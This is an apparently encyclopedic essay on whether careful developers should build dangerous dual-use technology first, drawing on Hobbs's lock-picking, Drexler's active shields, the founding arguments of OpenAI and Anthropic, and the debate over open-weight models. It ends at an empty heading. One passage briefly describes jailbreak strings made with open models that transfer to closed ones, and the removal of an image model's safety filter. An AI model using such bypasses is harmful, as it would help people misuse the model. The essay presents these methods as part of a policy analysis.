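# Should careful developers build dangerous technology first, to protect against those who would misuse it?

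## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Some technologies, usually called *dual-use*, can protect people or harm them on a large scale, depending on who holds them. Knowing how a virus spreads helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone start an epidemic. A program that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the engineer who repairs them. Nuclear physicists, virologists, security researchers and AI companies have all had to decide whether to build such a technology early and try to prepare a defence, or leave it alone and hope that others do too.

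Proponents of building first argue that the technology is coming whether or not any particular developer works on it, and that some of the people who would otherwise get there first are malicious or careless. In their view, a careful developer who gets there before them will understand the danger while few others can exploit it, and will have some time to design and deploy protections. By the time malicious actors obtain the technology, the world will have prepared for it. A developer who abstains gives up that time without preventing the technology, so they conclude that the people who fear it most may have the best reason to build it.

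A "careful developer" here means anyone who builds a dangerous technology intending to prevent harm, whether or not they behave carefully. A "malicious actor" is a person, group or state that would use the technology to cause serious harm.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude AI models to behave, gives a current version of the argument. Anthropic believes that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, and describes its own decision to build it as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company argues, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the front than to leave that place to developers who care less about safety. Much of the dispute is about whether powerful AI is coming regardless. A Canadian member of parliament, in an exchange on openparliament.ca, raised a slightly different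 worry, that if Canada and its treaty partners hold back while Russia or China carries on, they may find that they never developed the tools to defend themselves. A safety-focused developer could lead the field, as Anthropic's version proposes, without doing much to give defenders those tools.

### The locksmith who picks locks

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to England around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851 as a salesman for a New York lock company. He set out to discredit the two most respected locks of the day, the Bramah and the Chubb, and picked them both. The trade history *Hobbs & Co* credits him with forcing manufacturers to improve their products, and he also introduced new locks of his own. Many people thought it wrong to discuss such weaknesses openly, because doing so would teach dishonest people how to be dishonest. Hobbs and Dodd replied in their 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise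 on the Construction of Locks* that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew a good deal about lock-picking, so it was honest owners who stood to lose by ignorance.

Lock-picking is dual-use, since people can use the same skill to break into a stranger's house or to find flaws that a manufacturer should fix. A technology's purpose also isn't always clear from its design. For example, the essay *Beyond defensive technology* asks whether an anti-missile missile is the same as a missile.

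The *head start* is the time between the careful developer gaining a capability and malicious actors gaining it. Here, it is the time between Hobbs learning to open a Bramah lock and burglars learning to do so. *Adaptation time* is how long defenders need to find, make and spread protection once they know of the danger. Lock-makers have to design a better lock, and then shopkeepers have to buy it and fit it. If burglars catch up in two years and the new locks take five to reach most doors, the burglars have the advantage for three years, even if Hobbs meant well. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, applies the same idea to AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what malicious actors will soon be able to do.

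How much protection a head start gives depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which scholars of international relations define as the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply the term to knowledge, asking whether a given piece of it helps attackers or defenders more in the setting where they meet. The balance can differ even within locksmithing. Hobbs needed sixteen days to pick the Bramah lock, longer than a burglar would usually have, and the firm pointed out that the lock was forty years old, with iron parts where newer ones had steel. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive the master key of a whole building from one ordinary key. Shevlane and Dafoe cite his discovery as a case where defence is expensive, because the only complete remedy he knew was to give up master-keyed systems,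 and someone would have to change the locks by hand in each building.

The balance between attack and defence can also shift as both sides spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favoured attackers when spending was low and defenders when it was high. If so, a technology that looks hopeless to defend against early on could become manageable later, but investment could also stop when attackers have the greatest advantage.

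### Five assumptions

The argument needs five things to be true, at least to some degree.

1. Someone worse would build the technology anyway. Anthropic's chief executive took this view of AI in January 2026: if one company does not build it, wrote Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, "others will do so nearly as fast". Such a claim needs rivals with the capacity as well as the wish. Toner told the podcast 80,000 Hours that American chip companies defend sales to the United Arab Emirates by saying that China would otherwise make the same deal, a claim she considers totally disconnected from what China can actually supply.

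2. Going first gives a head start. Whoever is first has some lead by definition, but it can vanish quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Building is also not the only source of warning. Toner counts better forecasting of dangerous capabilities among the ways to lengthen the buffer, and a good forecast starts the defenders' clock before the capability exists.

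3. The head start becomes protection. Someone has to spend the time on defences, and the defences have to reach the people at risk. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measure, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to mount; it can train staff to recognise the emails, so that fewer succeed; and it can plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less. All three count as protection. For some technologies there may be very little to be had. *Would concentration of power be bad* argues that nobody could reliably defend against the cheap, widespread weapons that a superintelligent AI would make possible.

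4. Building does not arm the attackers faster than the defenders. A developer can arm attackers by publishing, by selling to the wrong customer, by losing files to a thief, or merely by showing that the thing can be done. The people who gain most from a publication, on Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Nuclear engineering is their example of knowledge that favours attack, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

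5. The careful developer does little harm itself. It can have accidents, and competition can wear down its caution. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) presents a model of two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both, in which their willingness to cut corners depends on how much each knows, how much performance safety costs them, and how hostile they are to each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a more basic objection in the case of AI. Their answer to the question in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* is a flat "No", because present techniques do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. If they are right, the good intentions of the builder hardly matter.

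The five assumptions do not all have to hold completely. A developer who is certain that rivals will succeed can accept weaker defences than one who has doubts, as some arithmetic shows.

### The break-even condition

The following condition is this reference's own illustration. It is not a published model, and its numbers are invented to show how the quantities interact. Let:

- *p* be the chance that a malicious actor gets the technology if the careful developer abstains;
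- *q* be the chance that a malicious actor gets it if the careful developer builds;
- *H* be the harm that the malicious actor would do;
- *d* be the share of that harm which defences prevent after the careful developer has built;
- *G* be the harm that the careful developer causes itself.

The expected harm on each side is then:

Abstaining costs *p* × *H*.

Building costs *G* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H*.

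Building first does less expected harm when the second figure is below the first. Solving for *d* gives the share of harm that defences must prevent before building pays:

*d* > 1 − (*p* × *H* − *G*) / (*q* × *H*)

Suppose *H* = 100, *G* = 5, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8. Building raises the malicious actor's chances from 60% to 80% because some knowledge leaks. The expected loss from abstaining is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If defences prevent half the harm (*d* = 0.5), the expected loss from building is 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the careful developer should build. If they prevent only 30%, the loss is 5 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 61, and the developer should abstain. The expected losses are equal at *d* = 0.3125. A developer who expects to prevent about a third of the harm is very close to this threshold, and could hardly measure *d* well enough to know which side it was on.

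The threshold moves a long way when the other numbers change. *H* stays at 100 throughout the table.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *G* | Share of harm that defences must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 | 31% |
| Malicious actors get the technology for certain either way | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5% |
| Building does not improve their chances | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 8% |
| Abstaining keeps the technology from most of them | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 | 69% |
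| The careful developer does more harm itself | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20 | 50% |

If malicious actors are sure to get the technology, even poor defences justify building it, which explains why people who favour going first stress inevitability so heavily. Halving *p* more than doubles the protection that defences must provide. If *p* falls to 0.05, the expected harm from malicious actors is no greater than the harm the careful developer causes, so even perfect defences cannot justify building.

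The head start has no symbol of its own but acts through *d*, which is close to zero when the head start is much shorter than the adaptation time.

One simplification favours building. The estimate of harm from abstaining assumes that no new defences are developed. Yet much of the preparation Toner proposes, such as stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA, needs no advanced AI. If such work prevented a fifth of the harm, the harm from abstaining would fall from 60 to 48. For building to break even, the careful developer's defences would then have to prevent a little over 46% of the harm, up from 31%.

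### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out time. It counts a malicious actor who gets the technology next year the same as one who gets it in fifteen years, although defenders could do a lot in the intervening years. Toner observes that once someone has reached a given level of AI performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. If so, *p* rises each year, and one developer's abstention may only cause a delay. That delay can still be useful, but the formula gives it no value. There is also more than one way to use a lead. Amodei proposed restricting autocracies' access to chips so that democracies gain a few years to "spend" on building AI more carefully. Using the time that way lowers *G* but does not by itself give anyone outside the laboratory a better defence.

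The argument also leaves out the technology's benefits. Restricting what an AI model knows about virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that it may also hinder students and scientists trying to combat disease. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such benefits out of their framework, and warn that it should be only one input to a decision about publishing. But counting the benefits does not automatically favour building now. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky rejects the choice between taking the gains immediately and never having them. He wants people to take the time to do the job properly.

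The formula's most serious omission is that it doesn't distinguish a certain, modest harm from a small chance of catastrophe. A value of 5 for *G* can stand for a certain harm of 5 or a 5% chance of a harm of 100. A society that could repeat the gamble many times might reasonably treat these as equal, but nobody can repeat a gamble that ends in extinction. Anthropic itself says that humanity can get some things wrong in the transition to powerful AI but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Anyone who takes that distinction seriously has to consider the size of the worst outcome on each side as well as the average.

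### Who disputes which quantity

Four positions divide the debate, and each disputes a different part of the sum.

- Those who want careful developers to go first dispute any low estimate of *p*, because they think that abstaining mostly hands the lead to someone worse.
- Those who would give the technology to everyone dispute that a high *d* depends on a head start, since they expect many well-equipped defenders to outmatch the attackers, although Open Forum's *Balance of terror* objects that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who argues this way about AI, exempts biological threats.
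- Those who would not build it at all dispute *d*, as the campaign group behind PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* does when it says that nobody knows how to defend against what advanced AI might invent, or they dispute *G*, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.
- Those who would build only the protective parts dispute that a higher *d* has to come with a higher *q*, and *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives their reasoning: nobody can safely make a potentially catastrophic technology better by releasing early versions and learning from the damage, so the defences should come first.

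## The case for careful developers going first

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler worked through the problem for a technology that did not yet exist. His book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build objects atom by atom, some of which could copy themselves. Drexler feared that a hostile or badly designed self-copying assembler, which he called a dangerous replicator, could spread through the living world too fast for anyone to stop it. In a passage that *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes, he imagined artificial bacteria turning the biosphere to dust within days, "at least if we make no preparation".

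### Drexler's active shields

Drexler wanted to prepare by building an *active shield*, an automated defence that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs. He wanted it working before anyone hostile could release one. But a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and engineers would need assemblers to build the shield. Drexler concluded that a period of danger was unavoidable. People could still influence who held the technology during that period, and he wanted the democracies to be the "leading force", his term for whoever developed it first.

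In Drexler's plan, the leading force would begin by making its own replicators safe, for instance by limiting how many times they could copy themselves or by making them depend on synthetic "vitamins" found only in the laboratory. It would then give the world assemblers that made only what their programs allowed, so that other groups had less reason to steal the technology or develop their own. It might also destroy the records of how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler thought these steps would only gain time, because somebody would eventually succeed independently. Engineers would use that time to test replicators and shields against each other inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a working space no wider than a human hair and a charge that burned the contents if anyone broke in. Drexler reckoned that if automated engineering ran a million times faster than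 human engineers, a one-year lead could provide a million years of design work.

Drexler also explained why he rejected the alternatives. If individual researchers refused to do the work, others would carry on. A ban in one country or alliance would, at best, give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide treaty would be hard to write, because ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to nanotechnology and AI in small steps with no natural stopping point. It would also be almost impossible to verify, because replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Drexler distrusted a secret, all-out programme too, because Soviet leaders would find out about it and might attack while they still could. He preferred that the democracies lead as openly as possible, with activists pressing for selective delays until the defences were ready.

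This plan depends heavily on one force staying far ahead. Drexler expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage and probably use it to stop opponents from catching up, so the shields would face only what attackers could build in secret. He admitted that the outcome of an open arms race between two powers with assemblers would be hard to predict. His shields therefore protect people from small groups, and the leading force protects them from everyone else. To protect people from the leading force itself, Drexler proposed checks and balances and public scrutiny.

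The shield is also dual-use. According to *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, it would have to copy itself to keep up with its targets, and the paper records the objection that such a system would itself be dangerous. A critic writing in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal", but admitted to having had no viable alternative. Drexler's best evidence that shields could work was that living things have defended themselves against molecular replicators for a billion years, though he granted that these defenses have often failed. A species can survive an epidemic that kills a large share of its members, but few people would call that adequate protection.

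### Why a ban might leave defenders worse off

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called on people to give up developing the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied later that year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted much of the warning, and expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he disputed the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology has no central programme to close, because it results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many separate projects pursue for their own reasons. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

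A ban that only responsible people obey does little to reduce the break-even condition's *p*, the chance that a malicious actor gets the technology. It also keeps those people from gaining the knowledge they would need for a defence. In remarks that appear in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil described the development of defensive technology as a race to which there was no alternative.

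He accepted some restrictions but disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists never build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design called the Broadcast Architecture, in which a replicator carries no copying instructions and must fetch them from a secure central server.

The philosopher Max More, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute, opposed even the narrow restrictions that Kurzweil favoured. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because careless or malicious developers would ignore it and only the responsible would be disarmed. He wanted open societies to speed up development instead, and to work on defences such as faster ways to decode and deactivate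 engineered pathogens.

More's comparison with disarmament works best for technologies that protect whoever has them. A state that holds a lethal virus gains no immunity to anyone else's virus and would still need a vaccine. Part of More's case also doesn't support going first for the sake of safety. He held that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he placed a high value on the search for knowledge and on relieving disease and ageing.

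### Do computer viruses show that defence works?

Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as a self-replicating threat that people had already faced. When viruses first appeared, some observers feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, people developed what he called an "immune system", and he put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He did not show how he arrived at that figure.

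He expected readers to object that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that this strengthened his point. Because the viruses are not usually deadly, more people are willing to release them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about stopping them. He thought the response to something that could kill on a large scale would be "vastly more intense".

However, an intense response can still be slow. A security company can write a rule for detecting a new computer virus and send it to customers within hours, and the owner of an infected machine can wipe it and restore the files from a backup. For a new pathogen, scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, then manufacturers have to produce it and health workers have to vaccinate people, and deaths from the disease can't be reversed. Kurzweil conceded that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in ordinary biology, although he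 hoped that nanotechnology might one day replace DNA and make it possible.

We also can't count on an intense defensive effort. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) still judged the United States poorly prepared for biological dangers five years after COVID-19 emerged. Kurzweil's percentage has another weakness because it compares total damage with total benefit. That is a reasonable way to judge a long series of small losses from which defenders can recover and learn, but it is little help in judging a threat whose first serious outbreak could kill millions.

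The example shows that defenders can withstand a threat that copies itself. It is weaker support for going first, because by Kurzweil's own account the immune system developed in response to viruses that were already spreading.

### Building harmful models in order to counter them

Zelikow and his co-authors, who include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, want the governments of the United States and its allies to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced AI. They are more exact than Drexler or Kurzweil about what a defender would have to build.

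Zelikow and colleagues propose that government evaluators start by testing commercial models for dangerous abilities and pushing them to do things an enemy might train them to do. But a hostile state could design its own model and train it on military, criminal or sensor data that no company has. AI companies have little commercial reason to look for such dangers, and lack the classified intelligence they would need to know where to look. Zelikow and colleagues conclude that governments and companies will probably have to create models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They call this a morally challenging necessity, and cite as a precedent vaccine research, in which scientists work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes develop them.

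Supporters of going first expect two benefits. Developers who build a harmful model may find countermeasures to it. They may also learn what signs such a project gives off, and can then tell intelligence agencies what to watch for abroad. They could give this warning even if they found no countermeasures.

The vaccine comparison is strongest when the pathogen already exists and threatens people. A government that trains a harmful model may create something no enemy has, which a thief could then steal. The co-authors accept that governments would have to regulate this work as they do research on the most extreme biological hazards. They also cite researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who doubt that the strictest level of security for AI models is feasible without significant government help.

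The co-authors do not claim that the defender must be in front. They compare the problem to mountaineering, with the defensive work as a "base camp" and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the summit, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human abilities across most kinds of mental work. The defensive work needs very advanced models, but whether governments should also push for AGI is a separate question, and the defenders might just follow others' efforts. So one can accept their whole case for studying dangerous AI without accepting that anyone has to win the race to AGI. Their case does give governments a reason to keep private companies at the frontier, because the co-authors see no prospect of public institutions matching those companies' money and staff.

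### The founding arguments of OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which later became part of a court case.

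A month later Altman sent Musk a plan, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Safety would be a "first-class requirement", and a board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this was not obvious. Altman also suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could release it as someone already doing the work. Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

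In both messages, protection depends on who is in charge, and neither describes a defence against people who would misuse AI. The founders soon disagreed about who should be in charge. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, reminded Musk that they were trying to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". All three worried that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create one. But Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the company structure he wanted would allow him to become a dictator himself. OpenAI's own account of the dispute (2024) quotes Musk arguing in early 2018 that only Tesla could hope to counterbalance Google. People who want to keep the lead from someone worse have to agree on who is worse, and OpenAI's founders had stopped agreeing within about two years.

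Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, argues in its constitution that a careful company should be at the front of AI development because somebody will be there anyway. Its newest statement is in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which became public on 26 October 2026. The company defines its purpose as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity" but tells investors that it cannot guarantee this, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports. A Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, picks out two further claims, that AI poses great threats that only AI can confront and that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer. These claims go beyond the constitution's argument because, if they are true, defenders need the dangerous capability itself. Reuters also points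 out, and Anthropic acknowledges, that more powerful systems are more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about deliberate misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In response, Anthropic combines guardrails with managed access, which limits the most sensitive capabilities to approved users.

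In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants any slowdown in frontier AI development to cover the whole industry. According to his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Both positions make sense if others will build the technology regardless. But a company with no interest in safety would tell its investors the same things, so this part of the prospectus is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives.

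### Four benefits that can come apart

Advocates of going first cite at least four benefits: knowing the threat, having time to prepare, influencing norms and law, and keeping someone worse from taking the lead. They tend to present these together, but a developer could have any one of them without the others.

Building a dangerous technology first can teach a developer about its risks. Amodei has written that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed that frontier AI poses very real risks to cybersecurity, with possible disruption to finance and critical infrastructure. But if a rival trained a similar model in the same week, a company that learned this would have no head start and little time to act on it.

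Time can also help people who know very little about the threat. A health ministry that has only a forecast can still stockpile protective equipment.

A company's influence on policy depends mostly on its standing. Altman planned to publish his letter on regulation once the laboratory was running, well before it could have built anything dangerous. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it aims to show policymakers a workable way to manage AI risks across the industry worldwide. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have sought policies such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, but that these are not enough. A company in third place could win such laws without learning anything new about defence. Whether this influence is a benefit depends on what the company asks for. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, regards the big AI companies'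 proposals as self-regulation under another name.

Keeping a worse developer from going first could matter even if no defence against the technology were possible. Suppose that whoever first builds a very powerful AI will be able to dominate everyone else. People would then have reason to prefer that a constitutional democracy got there before a violent dictatorship, even though neither could protect them from the technology.

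This is also the only one of the four benefits that requires being first in the world. Understanding a threat requires access to a system comparable to the attacker's. Gaining time requires being ahead of the malicious actors, who may be well behind the leading companies. Influencing a legislature requires being important enough for legislators to listen. A laboratory can therefore justify racing other laboratories only by showing that the particular rival it hopes to beat is worse. In his 2015 email, Altman named Google as that rival but did not explain what Google would do wrong.

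### How much of the threat has to be built?

Developers may be able to understand a threat without building all of it, just as a locksmith can sometimes see from a drawing that a lock is weak without making the tool that would open it. Some advocates of going first accept a version of this. Drexler expected engineers to prepare usefully by designing things before they had the means to build them. Zelikow and his co-authors leave open whether their base camp needs anyone to reach the summit. Kurzweil's position is less clear. In 2000 he backed the guideline against replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment, but around the release of his book *The Singularity Is Near* he said that defenders would still need self-replicating assemblers to fight malevolent ones, according to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*.

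Defenders of going first reply that some dangers appear only in the working system. This is a serious point about AI, because developers train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities one at a time. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Studying a design on paper would not reveal such capabilities. The reply has less force for a machine whose behaviour engineers can calculate in advance, as Drexler hoped they could with replicators they had designed from scratch.

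Even for AI, the argument for going first justifies building a system and testing it in isolation, but not releasing it. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after deployment, the developer has no head start, because its customers have had that ability for just as long and malicious ones may have found it first. To get a head start, the developer has to withhold the working system long enough to study it and warn the people at risk. That is expensive for a company that funds its research by selling access to its models.

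## The case for giving the technology to everyone

A developer who withholds a dangerous system from malicious actors also withholds it from nearly everyone they might attack. Advocates of openness think this does more harm than good. They expect defenders to outnumber attackers, so that a tool everyone has will do more for defence than for attack. They also doubt that anyone can keep such a tool secret for long, and they think that letting a small group decide who gets it is itself dangerous.

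### From locks to software

Hobbs and Dodd defended publishing lock-picking methods by arguing that burglars already knew them. Software researchers had a similar dispute more than a century later. People who found a flaw that attackers could exploit often reported it privately to the company that made the program. Some companies left the flaw unfixed because their customers didn't know about it. Starting in 1993, researchers published flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with enough detail for readers to exploit them. Supporters of this practice, known as *full disclosure*, argued that it warned users and shamed companies into fixing their products. Critics replied that it taught attackers about flaws before users had a fix to install. Many researchers now tell the company first and publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days.

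*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains why openness often favours defenders in ordinary software. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, so publication adds little to what they know. Programmers can usually write a patch that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to users. The argument for publishing is stronger for software than it was for locks, because new locks spread more slowly, but it depends on how easily people can make and spread repairs.

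### Good AI against bad AI

The AI version of the argument is mostly about *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Yann LeCun defended them for years as Meta's chief AI scientist. When the journalist Billy Perrigo asked him what would happen if someone programmed an AI to dominate others, LeCun replied that "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad ones, and compared them to police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, yet the police still have a legal monopoly on force in most of the country. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

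LeCun assumed that the good systems would be smarter, but giving everyone the same model does not make that true. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his 2024 letter on open models that defenders might still win because governments and large institutions have more computing power than most criminals. If everyone has a similar model, he wrote in a passage that Time quotes, those institutions can "check bad actors with less compute". This advantage depends on having more computers, so it helps a bank more than a dentist's office. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Meta's Llama.

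LeCun also doubted that criminals and terrorists could make much use of open AI. They would need money, talent and 2,000 specialised chips in a place nobody could detect, he said in remarks reported by Business Insider in December 2023. Running someone else's model is far cheaper than training one, though his description may be fair for a group that trains its own. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. A criminal may need only one good answer, and can download the model without paying to train it.

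In his 2024 letter, extracted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Zuckerberg also argued that secrecy would fail because adversaries are good at espionage and "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He thought that closing every model would leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's geopolitical adversaries. Seger and colleagues, who opposed opening the most capable models, also expected frequent leaks. But open release makes a model available to every criminal with an internet connection, while a stolen model may stay with the spies who took it.

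### The danger of gatekeepers

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that proprietary AI could let a few companies control everyone's "information diet". He considered this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else".

Zuckerberg developed the idea in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he argued, one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would repair their systems and the world would become safer. However, a court gives both sides notice and time to prepare, and a judge enforces the rules. Hackers choose whom to attack and when, and the victim may not find out until the attack is over.

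Meta plans to offer this access by running free AI assistants for billions of people and by letting anyone download some of its models. Meta is still a gatekeeper for the assistants, because it can change or withdraw them. It loses that control over models people download, but Zuckerberg does not promise to release everything. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". By August 2026 Meta was opening a model called Muse Glimmer and, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), planned to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta was also giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. That reduces Zuckerberg's control somewhat, but a small group still decides what is safe for everyone else to have.

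David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in Open Forum, calls it a "sleight-of-hand" to present the choice as one between open access and a sinister concentration of power. Elected governments could regulate access without keeping the best AI for themselves. This weakens the case against gatekeepers, although people who distrust their own government may not be reassured.

Distributing models also doesn't necessarily distribute power. Zuckerberg acknowledges that a self-improving AI system might use its computers so efficiently that it had more intelligence than everyone else combined. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to prevent this, with most of it serving ordinary people's goals. Safety would then depend on what a few very large companies do with their data centres, even if everyone can download a model.

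A critic in Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may be unable to control the systems at all. Zuckerberg answers that billions of people will not adopt AI agents they distrust, so mass adoption would mean that developers had solved the problem. But people often trust products that later turn out to be unsafe.

### Did Zuckerberg exempt biological threats?

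Zuckerberg treated biological threats differently from other risks, though Wroe's claim that he exempted them from his strategy is a little strong. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, he argued that broad access was the answer to many risks, including cybersecurity risks. For biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The op-ed's Romanian translation, *Mark Zuckerberg, editorial în WSJ despre viitorul Inteligenței Artificiale*, has one sentence on biology and no proposal to withhold any model.

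In his August essay, Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risks because there are few precedents. He observes that malicious actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because cyberattacks are more profitable. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy".

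Zuckerberg is conceding that wide distribution is not enough by itself. Controls on dangerous materials require someone to decide who gets access, and a company that reduces the biological risk in its models will probably have to limit what users can do with them.

Wroe goes further and argues that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for cybersecurity. This doesn't follow, because patches reach people much faster than vaccines do, so openness could work for computers and fail for epidemics. But Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" in general. If the balance differs between technologies, he has to show for each one that defenders gain more than attackers.

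His promise to adjust the strategy later is also hard to keep with open models. Meta could stop releasing new ones, but it couldn't recall the ones people had already downloaded.

### Why an open model differs from an open program

Zuckerberg bases his case for openness in cybersecurity on the history of open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. Those fixes repair the software itself, but with AI, as Wroe points out, the main worry is that someone will deliberately misuse a model that works properly.

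In 2023 Seger and colleagues gave several reasons why the software comparison might fail. Users could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. They could also *fine-tune* an open model (train it further on examples of their choice) without the developer seeing those examples. Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Researchers had used open models to generate strings of characters that made AI systems comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

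Repairs are harder as well. Developers do not understand the inner workings of advanced models well enough to trace every fault, and they often cannot remove a fault completely. Users also have less reason to install a repair. A software patch normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to an AI model may prevent the user from doing something they want to do. Anyone who intends to misuse the model will keep the old version.

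Seger and colleagues concluded that opening AI favours attackers more than opening software does. They called this conclusion tentative because the balance would vary between models and uses, and people might develop better defences. They thought some future models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe to open later. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably still below the level at which the most extreme risks begin.

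### Lambert's second thoughts

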